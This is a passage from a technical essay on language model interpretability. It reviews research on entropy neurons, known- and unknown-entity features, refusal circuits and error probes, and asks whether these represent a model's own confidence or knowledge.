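To show that the neurons work through it, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each one and then restored the component of the logits along $v_{\text{freq}}$ to its earlier value. If $l$ are the original logits and $l^{-i}$ the logits after ablating neuron $i$, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde{l}^{-i} = l^{-i} + \frac{(l - l^{-i}) \cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}} \rVert^2}\, v_{\text{freq}}$$

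For five selected neurons, the correction removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model have similar neurons, although the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small had much more influence on the distance from the frequency distribution.

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely moves the output towards the token frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. It works in this direction because the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. On ordinary text where the model is right, the neuron increases entropy. On repeated text its activation rises, and when the researchers fixed its activation at the average, entropy went up, so there the neuron was making the model more certain.

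The same neuron can raise or lower certainty. Suppose it adds −1, 0 and 1 to the logits of a common word, a less common word and a rare word. If the logits were 3, 1 and 0, they become 2, 1 and 1, and the probability of the common word falls from 0.84 to 0.58. If they were 0, 1 and 3, they become −1, 1 and 4, and the probability of the rare word rises from 0.84 to 0.95. The neuron changes the logits in the same way in both cases, but its effect on certainty depends on which word the model was going to predict. In repeated text, the next token is often a rare one that the model can copy with confidence, which might explain the reversal.

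Later work has mostly focused on rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) described neurons in the last feed-forward layer that disproportionately influence rare tokens and become specialised over distinct phases of training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) concluded that this specialisation is spread over many neurons rather than forming a separate module. Both findings suggest that these components handle particular kinds of words, and that certainty changes as a by-product.

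### Conflicts, retrieved documents and instruction tuning

If entropy neurons reduce confidence during copying, they might also affect whether a model follows its prompt or what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can follow the context and answer "Italy", follow its training and answer "France", or give another answer. The researchers ablated the entropy neurons in five models and compared the effect with that of ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

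The neurons did affect the answer more than most random sets did, at the 91st to 99th percentile depending on the model. But the ablation changed the type of answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the context after the ablation, with the average for random sets in brackets:

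| Model | From some other answer | From stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

The evidence that these neurons favour stored knowledge over the context is weak. Phi-1.5 and Mistral were the only models in which removing them moved more answers from stored knowledge to the context than removing random neurons did. In four of the models, the neurons seem to reduce the context's influence mostly when the competing answer is not the stored one.

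Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, which doesn't change when all logits shrink by the same factor. The changed answers must therefore come from whatever direct effect the neurons still have on individual logits. The team also found that the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B don't have unusually large weights, unlike those in GPT-2, and selected neurons by their variance and null-space share alone. Different studies may therefore be using the name "entropy neurons" for somewhat different neurons.

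A second line of work studies models that answer from documents they are given. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) asked why entropy is a poor guide to whether such answers are faithful to the documents. On correct answers that relied on copying, ablating five induction heads made the answers less likely and raised the entropy, so the heads' net effect is to make these answers more certain. But ablating them also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons, while ablating random heads had almost no effect on it. Ablating the entropy neurons lowered the entropy, so the induction heads partly offset their own effect by making these neurons more active.

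Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this is why some correct answers receive high entropy. To correct for this, they multiply the entropy by a measure that is low when induction heads are active, and the resulting score matched or beat the best existing methods in most of their tests. This doesn't show that the entropy neurons cause the false alarms, though. Activity in induction heads predicted faithful answers moderately well by itself, so combining it with entropy could improve the score even if the neurons don't cause the false alarms.

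Entropy neurons might also help explain why models become more confident after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found lower answer entropy and higher stated confidence after this training on every benchmark, without consistent gains in accuracy. On one set of science questions, a Llama model became significantly more confident while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with similar weights, and concluded that they cannot explain the difference in confidence. But it compared the neurons' output weights, not how active they are, so the same neurons could still contribute if the tuned model activates them less.

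### What the five tests show

Repeated text provides strong evidence against the natural proposal that an entropy neuron represents the model's uncertainty about the next word. In the second copy of a passage, the model is more certain than in the first, and with good reason, so a signal for uncertainty should go down. Instead, the strongest entropy neuron becomes more active.

A better proposal is that the neuron represents overconfidence, meaning that the model's current prediction is stronger than its reliability warrants. This fits the increase on repeated text. It also fits the loss calculation, since training rewards shrinking the logits exactly where they are too large. A prediction can be overconfident only because it can be right or wrong, so a state that represents overconfidence would be a metarepresentation in the lighter sense. The tests have to establish whether entropy neurons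 represent overconfidence.

The source test gives no support in the repeated-text case, because a simple program that searches for repeated strings could predict much of the rise in activation from the text alone. Disabling an induction head lowers the activation even though the text stays the same, but this shows only that the signal passes through the head, which would be true of any signal the head computes about the text.

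The neurons do better on the separation test. Their activation can vary while the part of the last vector that determines the ranking stays fixed, and the null space makes this separation unusually clean. But entropy neurons help to produce the output's entropy, which they could do without representing it, so a correlation between the two isn't evidence that they measure it. Research on human decisions distinguishes first-order accounts, on which confidence is based directly on the signals that drive the choice, from second-order accounts, on which it involves distinct signals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and treats the work on entropy neurons as evidence about the output's calibration, not about how a model computes a representation of its confidence.

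To pass the generality test, the neurons would have to respond to overconfidence from many causes, including half-remembered facts, ambiguous sentences and repeated text. Most of the detailed evidence comes from repetition, and even there one neuron responds to the start of a repeat while others respond to its continuation. Stolfo and colleagues leave question answering and reasoning to future research. In the "Mes" example, the strongest neuron also responds to something other than exact repetition, but one example isn't enough to identify what.

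These neurons fail the use test because of their position. They are in the last feed-forward layer, so only the normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax follow them. The normalisation includes their output in the vector's length and divides by that length, as it does with everything else in the vector. No later layer can use their activation, which can affect the processing of later tokens only through the token the model chooses. The signal therefore can't make the model search the prompt in one situation and qualify its answer in another. If a model says it is unsure, it has to get this from somewhere else, such as features for unknown names or the confidence signals that form after an answer.

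A follower of Millikan could still argue that the normalisation and the softmax together consume the signal. Shrinking the logits improves the model's predictions when it is overconfident, so the signal's content would be that the model is overconfident. But the same reasoning implies that the kimu's brain state represents the absence of predators. One could equally say that the neuron detects copying, and that training has connected it to lower certainty because copying sometimes goes wrong. The normalisation would treat the signal the same way in either case.

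Cases where the model copies without being overconfident would separate the two readings in the error test. The correct, document-based answers that Kuleshova and colleagues studied come close, because copying activates the entropy neurons even though the answer is right. But a model can be overconfident even when its answer is right, since a 99% prediction is overconfident if such predictions come true only 90% of the time. A proper test would group copied answers by how well calibrated the model is on them without the entropy neurons, and check whether the neurons respond less where it is already calibrated. Until someone does this, the evidence is compatible with a detector of copying that does not represent the model's confidence.

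Token frequency neurons are a weaker candidate for metarepresentation. The same neuron makes the model less certain on one kind of text and more certain on another, so it can't represent a level of certainty. If it represents anything, the best guess is something about how common the likely next words are, which is first-order content.

### What would have to come in from upstream

An entropy neuron's activation depends on a single weighted sum of the residual stream, followed by a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

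$$n = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

The neuron therefore cannot measure on its own how far the leading answer is ahead. That would require comparing the two highest logits, which belong to different tokens in different sentences. In the Zurich example they belong to "Switzerland" and "Austria", and after "Mes" to two quite different tokens. No single weighted sum gives the gap between them in every case, so an earlier component would have to compute some summary of the model's confidence and write it along a direction that $w_{\text{in}}$ picks up.

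The neuron represents the model's uncertainty or overconfidence only if its input depends on the state of the prediction, and not merely on cues in the text that tend to accompany it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the text the same and changing how strongly the model predicts the answer. For the Zurich question, this would mean patching the activity at the city's name with activity from a run in which the recall is weaker, then checking whether the neuron's input changes. The experimenter would also need to check that the input stays the same across different texts on which the model is equally reliable. If the input followed the state of the prediction in both tests, and did so for conflicts and ambiguous sentences as well as recalled facts, that would be good evidence that something upstream carries information about the model's own confidence.

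Stolfo and colleagues traced the entropy neurons' inputs only in repeated text, where the evidence suggests a generic signal that copying is happening. In one sense this signal is about the model's processing, since induction heads produce it, but it could just as easily be a signal that the text repeats. If researchers found a genuine summary of confidence, the upstream direction carrying it would be a better candidate for a metarepresentation than the entropy neurons, which would be just one of the components that could read it.

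## Features that separate known names from unknown ones

Some features that form partway through the network, upstream of the entropy neurons, may represent the model's own state. At the last token of a name, some of these features are active almost only when the model can recall facts about the person or thing named, and others almost only when it can't. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

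### Choosing features that work for players, films, songs and cities

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. The models had to supply attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace, a film's director or a city's country. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded names with exactly one right answer.

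These labels depend on what a particular model can recall, not on how famous the name is. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are rough. A model may correctly guess an attribute such as a song's genre without knowing the song, or know a film but not the attributes they asked about. Discarding the middle group also removes many names that the model has seen but knows little about, and these are probably the most useful for distinguishing familiarity from knowledge.

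Using sparse autoencoders, they then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of a known name ($f^{\text{known}}$) and of an unknown one ($f^{\text{unknown}}$). The difference is the feature's separation score:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75, the difference between the two rates. For known names, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that aren't specific to one type of name, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. A feature that scores 0.9 on players but 0.2 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

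In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and measured how often each feature was active on the titles:

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
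|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity feature did not activate on a quarter to a half of the songs. Not all of these cases are errors, because some titles may have appeared in the training data and a new song can share its title with an old one.

### Effects on refusals, attention and a yes-or-no question

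Google trained the chat versions of Gemma 2 to decline some questions they can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names while adding the unknown-entity feature's vector at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model normally refused some of these questions, but with the vector added it refused nearly all of them, for all four types of name. Adding the known-entity feature's vector slightly reduced refusals. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

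They also removed the direction from the model. If $d$ is the feature's vector with length 1, written as a row, they changed every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream to

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{T} d$$

which subtracts the part of each row that points along $d$, so that no component can write in that direction any more. Refusals dropped sharply. This is in one way better evidence than steering, because it takes away something the model normally uses instead of adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream. Both effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals at all.

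The effect of steering depends on its strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it doesn't know, came from Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400, that it couldn't find a player with that name. At 1,100, it produced an instruction to associate him with baseball.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Two of the attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a name when the name is known. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's effect with those of ten random features. The known-entity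 feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more in nine comparisons for the 2B model and ten for Llama, but in only one for the 9B model, where the second-best unknown-entity feature worked much better.

The last experiment asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no" and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Adding the unknown-entity feature to questions about known names lowered this difference, and adding the known-entity feature to questions about unknown names raised it, though only slightly. The model leaned towards "Yes" for unknown names even without steering, so its answers were a worse guide to its knowledge than its features were.

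The unknown-entity feature may cause the ignorance it seems to indicate. If it stops later heads from attending to the name, no attribute reaches the final position, and the model might refuse because the attribute is missing. The feature would then be a modulating signal, and the refusal would be a response to its effects. An experimenter could check this by steering the feature while holding every head's attention at its normal values. If the model still refused, some later component would have to be responding to the feature directly.

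### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, responds to names. They replaced its feed-forward layers with a substitute network of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, kept the original model's attention patterns, and worked out which features raise or lower which others on a given prompt. They then checked the resulting diagrams by changing the same features in the original model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

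When the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the second case, features related to sport still pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be active by default. They also receive input from "unfamiliar name" features, which seem to be active whenever a name appears because their input comes from the individual tokens of the name and from a feature for first names in general. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the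 "can't answer" group. This analysis held the attention patterns fixed, so the suppression doesn't have to go through attention, at least in this model.

The interventions mostly agreed with the diagram. Raising the "known" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Lowering them on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But raising the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make it refuse, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

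If this account is right, the model doesn't need to detect that a fact is missing, because the "unfamiliar name" features are active unless something turns them off. They could still represent ignorance, just as a green light above a parking space can indicate that the space is free even if it stays on until a sensor detects a car. But the "known" features would do the detecting, so what the mechanism as a whole represents would depend on what activates them.

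The "known" features sometimes block a refusal when they shouldn't. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. When a user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the "known" features were inactive, and the model responded that it couldn't name one with confidence.

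### Strange spelling, frequent names or stored facts

The "known" features could detect a fact about the text, such as whether a name has a familiar spelling, or a fact about training, such as how often the name occurred in the data. They could also detect a fact about the model, namely that it has stored information about the thing the name refers to. All three usually occur together, so the source test and the error test are especially important here.

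Ferrando and colleagues tested the simplest version of the first reading, that the features respond to how predictable a token is from the text before it. After "Michael", for example, "Jordan" is much more likely than "Joordan". They measured each feature's activation and the token's probability across a large sample of web text, and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.07 in all three models. This test is weaker than it seems, since the features in the Gemma models are active on less than 1% of tokens, and their correlation with anything over all tokens will probably be small. They are active so rarely mostly because they need a name to activate. Tokens on which the unknown-entity feature was active did tend to be less predictable than others. Measuring the correlation among names only would be a fairer test.

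Better evidence that spelling isn't the whole explanation comes from Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. He used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones for each of four types: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Instead of looking for individual features, he measured how concentrated the activity of a feed-forward layer was at the end of the question. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of his two measures is

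$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

which is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally. He reported results as AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random pair, one from each group, in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. For athletes, the better measure separated famous from obscure real names at 0.97–1.00 in every model. Obscure real names have ordinary Polish spelling, so strange spelling can't explain this.

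Spelling plays some role. The signal separated obscure names from invented ones at 0.70–0.82, which a pure familiarity signal would hardly do if the models knew nothing about either. However, the models may have been partly familiar with some of the obscure names. The number of tokens in a name separated famous from invented athletes at only 0.61–0.68.

How often a name appeared in training is much harder to rule out. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, estimated this from Wikipedia page views and asked Llama 3 8B to complete factual statements about each subject. It completed 5% correctly for the least-viewed subjects and 52% for the most-viewed. Someone could therefore use page views to predict quite well which names the model has facts about, without examining the model, so failing the source test in this way would not count against the stored-facts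 reading. A better version of the test would compare two models on the same names. If one model has facts about a name and the other doesn't, and each model's features match the facts it has, the text can't explain the difference.

The error test needs names for which frequency and stored facts come apart:

| | The model can recall the facts | The model can't recall the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | Both readings predict "known" | Frequency predicts "known", stored facts predict "unknown" |
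| Rare name | Frequency predicts "unknown", stored facts predict "known" | Both readings predict "unknown" |

Ferrando and colleagues probably collected some names that belong in the bottom left cell, rare names that a model knows well, but they didn't report how the features respond to them. There is more evidence for the top right cell, though mostly from related signals. Brzezinka had each model answer a question about every famous athlete five times, and another language model judged the answers. Under the strict standard, the models got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Yet even the smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from invented ones with a score of 0.95.

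The small models mostly got the athlete's identity right but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Part of the failure rate also came from the strict judge, which made no allowance for answers that ran out of space. So the 1.5B model did have something stored about many of these people. The signal is correct if it represents that the model has some facts about a name, but often wrong if it represents that the model will answer correctly. Similarly, the model had evidently stored that Karpathy works on deep learning, since it chose a plausible paper, but it couldn't name one he wrote.

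Strong associations can also mislead a model. Cheang and colleagues note that a model may name Chicago instead of Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in its training data. They classified an error as "associated" if blocking attention to the name changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Associated errors made up 1% of completions for the least-viewed subjects and 14% for the most-viewed. After refusal training, models declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. It seems easy to train a model to refuse when it lacks information about a name, and hard when it has the wrong information.

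Models can also mistake an unknown name for a known one. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. This is evidence about the models' answers, not their features, and a few of the invented names may belong to real people. But it suggests that a name can seem familiar to a model that has no facts about anyone with that name.

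### Removing facts and adding them

The most direct way to separate the readings is to change what a model knows and then re-examine the features. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, while looking for better ways to make models forget people. They used gradient ascent, a common method that trains a model to make text about a person less likely. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B for 20 people, stopping when the model answered none of the test questions correctly or the training run ended. The known-entity features then responded less often to the people's names, but the unknown-entity features did not respond more.

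The features only partly followed the loss of correct answers, possibly because the model still stored the facts. Yamashita and colleagues also converted the activation at the end of each name into scores for vocabulary tokens, and counted how many of the top 50 were related to the person. Gradient ascent left this share almost unchanged, which suggests that it mainly stopped the model from expressing what it had stored. If so, the features were roughly right about what the model had stored, and wrong only if they represent that the model can answer. The result doesn't show whether the features track stored facts or familiarity, because gradient ascent doesn't remove the model's past exposure to a name.

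Yamashita and colleagues' method trains the model to lower the known-entity features and raise the unknown-entity ones at a target person's name. For 100 people, accuracy on questions about them fell from 81.1% to 46.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.1% to 57.1% in Gemma 2 9B, while accuracy for other people changed little. This shows that the features and recall are closely linked, but the training changed the model's weights, so recall may have fallen because later layers responded to the altered features or because the weight changes damaged the stored facts.

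Adding facts would be more informative. An experimenter could invent two sets of names and train a model on both equally often, with facts about one set and only empty mentions of the other. Only the first set should become "known" if the features represent stored facts, whereas both should if the features respond to frequency. The models in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which learned facts about new individuals after their main training, would be a suitable starting point. They became overconfident about wrong answers as they acquired knowledge, but the experiments did not check the recognition features.

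### A standing competence or a current state

The known-entity feature is active on the title in "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men", where nobody has asked a question, so there is no answer whose strength or reliability it could represent. At best it represents a *standing competence*, something the model could do if needed, such as recalling the film's director. A *current state* is something happening in this run, such as the activity that carries "Switzerland" to the end of the Zurich question. A person's ability to speak French is a standing competence, which they have even when asleep, while having a French word on the tip of their tongue is a current state.

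A feature that forms at a name in an early layer can't register a failure of recall that happens in a later one. Suppose an experimenter blocks the attention that carries "Switzerland" away from the name "Zurich". The model still has the competence, but recall fails, and the feature doesn't change. Nor can the feature depend on a question that comes after the name, since information in these models moves only from earlier positions to later ones. It has the same value whether the user goes on to ask for Zurich's country or for the name of its third-oldest bakery.

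Whether a metarepresentation can be about a standing competence, such as knowing facts about Zurich, depends on whether facts stored in the weights count as representations before anything retrieves them. If they do, a feature with the content "this model has facts about Zurich" describes a property the weights have because of what they represent, and it would be a metarepresentation on the lighter notion. If only activations count, the feature represents a disposition of the model, much as a gauge might represent how far a car could drive. In either case, a single feature almost certainly can't be a metarepresentation on the demanding notion.

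The known-entity feature might instead represent a current state of the model. Cheang and colleagues describe factual recall as starting in the early layers, which add attributes of the subject to the vector at its name. A feature in a middle layer could respond to whether this has happened. In Llama 3 8B, the vector at the name was about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but nearly the same length for associated errors. An experimenter could test whether the feature responds to the added attributes by stopping the early feed-forward layers from adding them at a known name and checking whether the feature's activation falls. If it does, the feature depends on first-order activity in that run and not just on recognising the name.

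Ferrando and colleagues are cautious about the scope of their claim. They note that this kind of knowledge awareness may be specific to factual recall and doesn't imply other forms of self-knowledge. The abstract on the conference website uses the stronger wording ["shows that models can have self-knowledge"], where the current version has "suggests that models might".

The features have several uses. Raising the unknown-entity feature makes later attention heads attend less to the name, makes the chat model refuse, and makes it more likely to answer "No" when a user asks whether it knows the name. Each response would make sense if the feature meant that the model has no facts to retrieve, so the features do much better on the use test than entropy neurons. On Dretske's account, chat training may have given the features a new function, if it connected them to refusal because they indicate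 missing knowledge. But each response would also make sense if the feature meant that the name is unfamiliar, so the kimu problem arises here too. The uses also differ between models. In Brzezinka's experiment, the Polish models had an almost perfect signal for familiarity, yet their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes contained only two refusals and one hedge.

### A feature for the word "unknown"

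A feature that forms after the question could be about a current state, and Ferrando and colleagues looked for one that predicts wrong answers. They read the residual stream of chat models just before the answer began, leaving out the questions that the models refused. For each feature they compared its average activation before correct answers and before errors:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n_{\text{error}}}}$$

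Here $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers. A large $t$, positive or negative, means the two averages differ by a lot relative to how much the activations vary. The best feature in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, separated correct from wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 73.2 on a scale of 100. Questions about players were excluded because the model refused almost all of them.

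In a large collection of web pages, the feature was most active on passages about missing information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, a game's unannounced platforms, and a patient's undisclosed condition. It also raises the scores of tokens associated with things being unknown. The simplest interpretation is that it represents the ordinary concept of the unknown, which applies to fires and patients as much as to a model's own knowledge.

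The feature can still be useful as evidence. Someone who thinks "the answer is unknown to me" uses the same concept as someone who thinks "the cause of the fire is unknown", so a model that represented its own ignorance might well use this feature to do it. But the feature alone doesn't show whose ignorance is being represented. When the model is asked about an obscure film, the feature's activity could mean something about the model, namely that it lacks the answer, but it could also mean that the answer isn't public or that the reply is likely to contain a word like "unknown".

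Ordinary text can't easily show whether a feature represents the model's own ignorance or the ordinary concept of something being unknown, because a model reading about a fire of unknown cause doesn't know the cause either. An experimenter would need passages where the model and the characters differ in what they know. In a story set in 1850, doctors may not know what causes cholera, although the model does. In a story about a village fête, everyone present may know who won the cake competition, although the model doesn't. A feature for the model's own ignorance should be active in the second story and not the first, and a feature for the ordinary concept should do the reverse.

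Some models may also lack such features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search through a dictionary of 32,768 features for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The direction that led to refusals consisted of features for a style of reply, and only one of them, which promotes the opening word "As", had the causal effect. The features most strongly associated with wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing and formatting, and none marked an answer as wrong. This is weak evidence that the model has no such signal, because one dictionary for one small model can easily miss a feature. But the result is a reason not to infer from a model's refusals that it represents its own ignorance, since the feature that produces them may only affect how the reply begins.

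## Hidden states that predict whether an answer will be wrong

Even if no single feature marks an answer as wrong, a model's activations may still contain that information as weak signals spread across many neurons, which a probe can combine.

### Building and scoring an error probe

To build an error probe, an experimenter labels a model's answers 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position as a vector $h$, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

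$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The score that counts comes from questions that played no part in the fitting.

The usual measure is again AUROC, here the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would not change the AUROC. AUROC therefore differs from calibration, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that is right 70% of the time and always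 reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported that models were fairly well calibrated when asked whether their own answers were true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers, or probes, on hidden states and made a strong claim in their paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), examined cases where a probe and the model's output disagree, using two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions. On true-or-false claims, GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. The gap was smaller on science questions, 84.1% against 88.6%, and less than one point on general yes-or-no questions. The probe did better mostly because its predictions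 were less confident on uncertain questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only for the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors of its own.

A probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from labelled examples of the task. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs to give it similar help, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the claims, but trailed it by 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions. So a probe that outperforms a model's output doesn't by itself show that the model had the answer and withheld it.

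### Where in the answer the signal is

Most early probes read either the end of the question or the end of the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models write answers of any length and probed every position. They paid special attention to the "exact answer" tokens, the ones whose replacement would make the answer right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", this is "Hartford". They left out replies in which the model refused to answer. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models on trivia questions and on mathematics:

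| | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The last row uses the lowest logit among the answer's tokens as a measure of confidence, without a probe. It is the best of the simple methods that Orgad and colleagues tried. The probe at the exact answer does better in every case, by a wide margin for Mistral and a narrow one for Llama on trivia. The activations therefore contain some information about errors that the model's confidence in its words does not. This is modest evidence on the separation test, because most of what the probe detects could still be the strength of the answer.

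The signal was already strong at the end of the question, faded as the model began to write, and peaked at the exact answer. A probe at the end of the question is applied before the model samples an answer, so if the model sometimes answers "Hartford" and sometimes "New Haven", both answers get the same score. At best, that score indicates how likely the model is to get the question right, while the score from a probe at "Hartford" can depend on the answer itself.

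Orgad and colleagues next drew 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of the answers, and trained a second set of probes to recognise each pattern from the activations. The probes scored 0.84–0.90, depending on the model, at recognising questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 at recognising questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. It seems much easier to detect from the activations that a model has no settled answer than that its settled answer is wrong.

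They also used the exact-answer probe to pick one of the 30 answers, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was minimal for trivia questions that the model mostly got right, and reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model showed no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still give another one. This describes the result fairly, but some of the gain may come from the probe's training on many labelled answers to similar questions.

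### Probes that do not carry over

If a model had a general state meaning "this answer is probably wrong", a probe that found it on trivia questions should also work on arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, the chance level, but the probes did little better than predictions from the logits alone, even though the scoring counted a probe that consistently ranked answers the wrong way round as a success. Probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another, or between common-sense reasoning tasks. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one.

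Many successful probes were trained on artificial lists of true and false sentences. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic set of statements and only partly confirmed the earlier findings. They also found it hard to generalize the probes to text that models had generated themselves.

Under the generality test, these results are evidence against a general error signal, but they may partly reflect how the probes were trained. A probe learns whatever best separates right from wrong answers in its training data. If a cue specific to trivia does this slightly better than a general signal, the probe will rely on that cue and then fail on arithmetic, even though the general signal is present in both. Training on varied questions makes this less likely.

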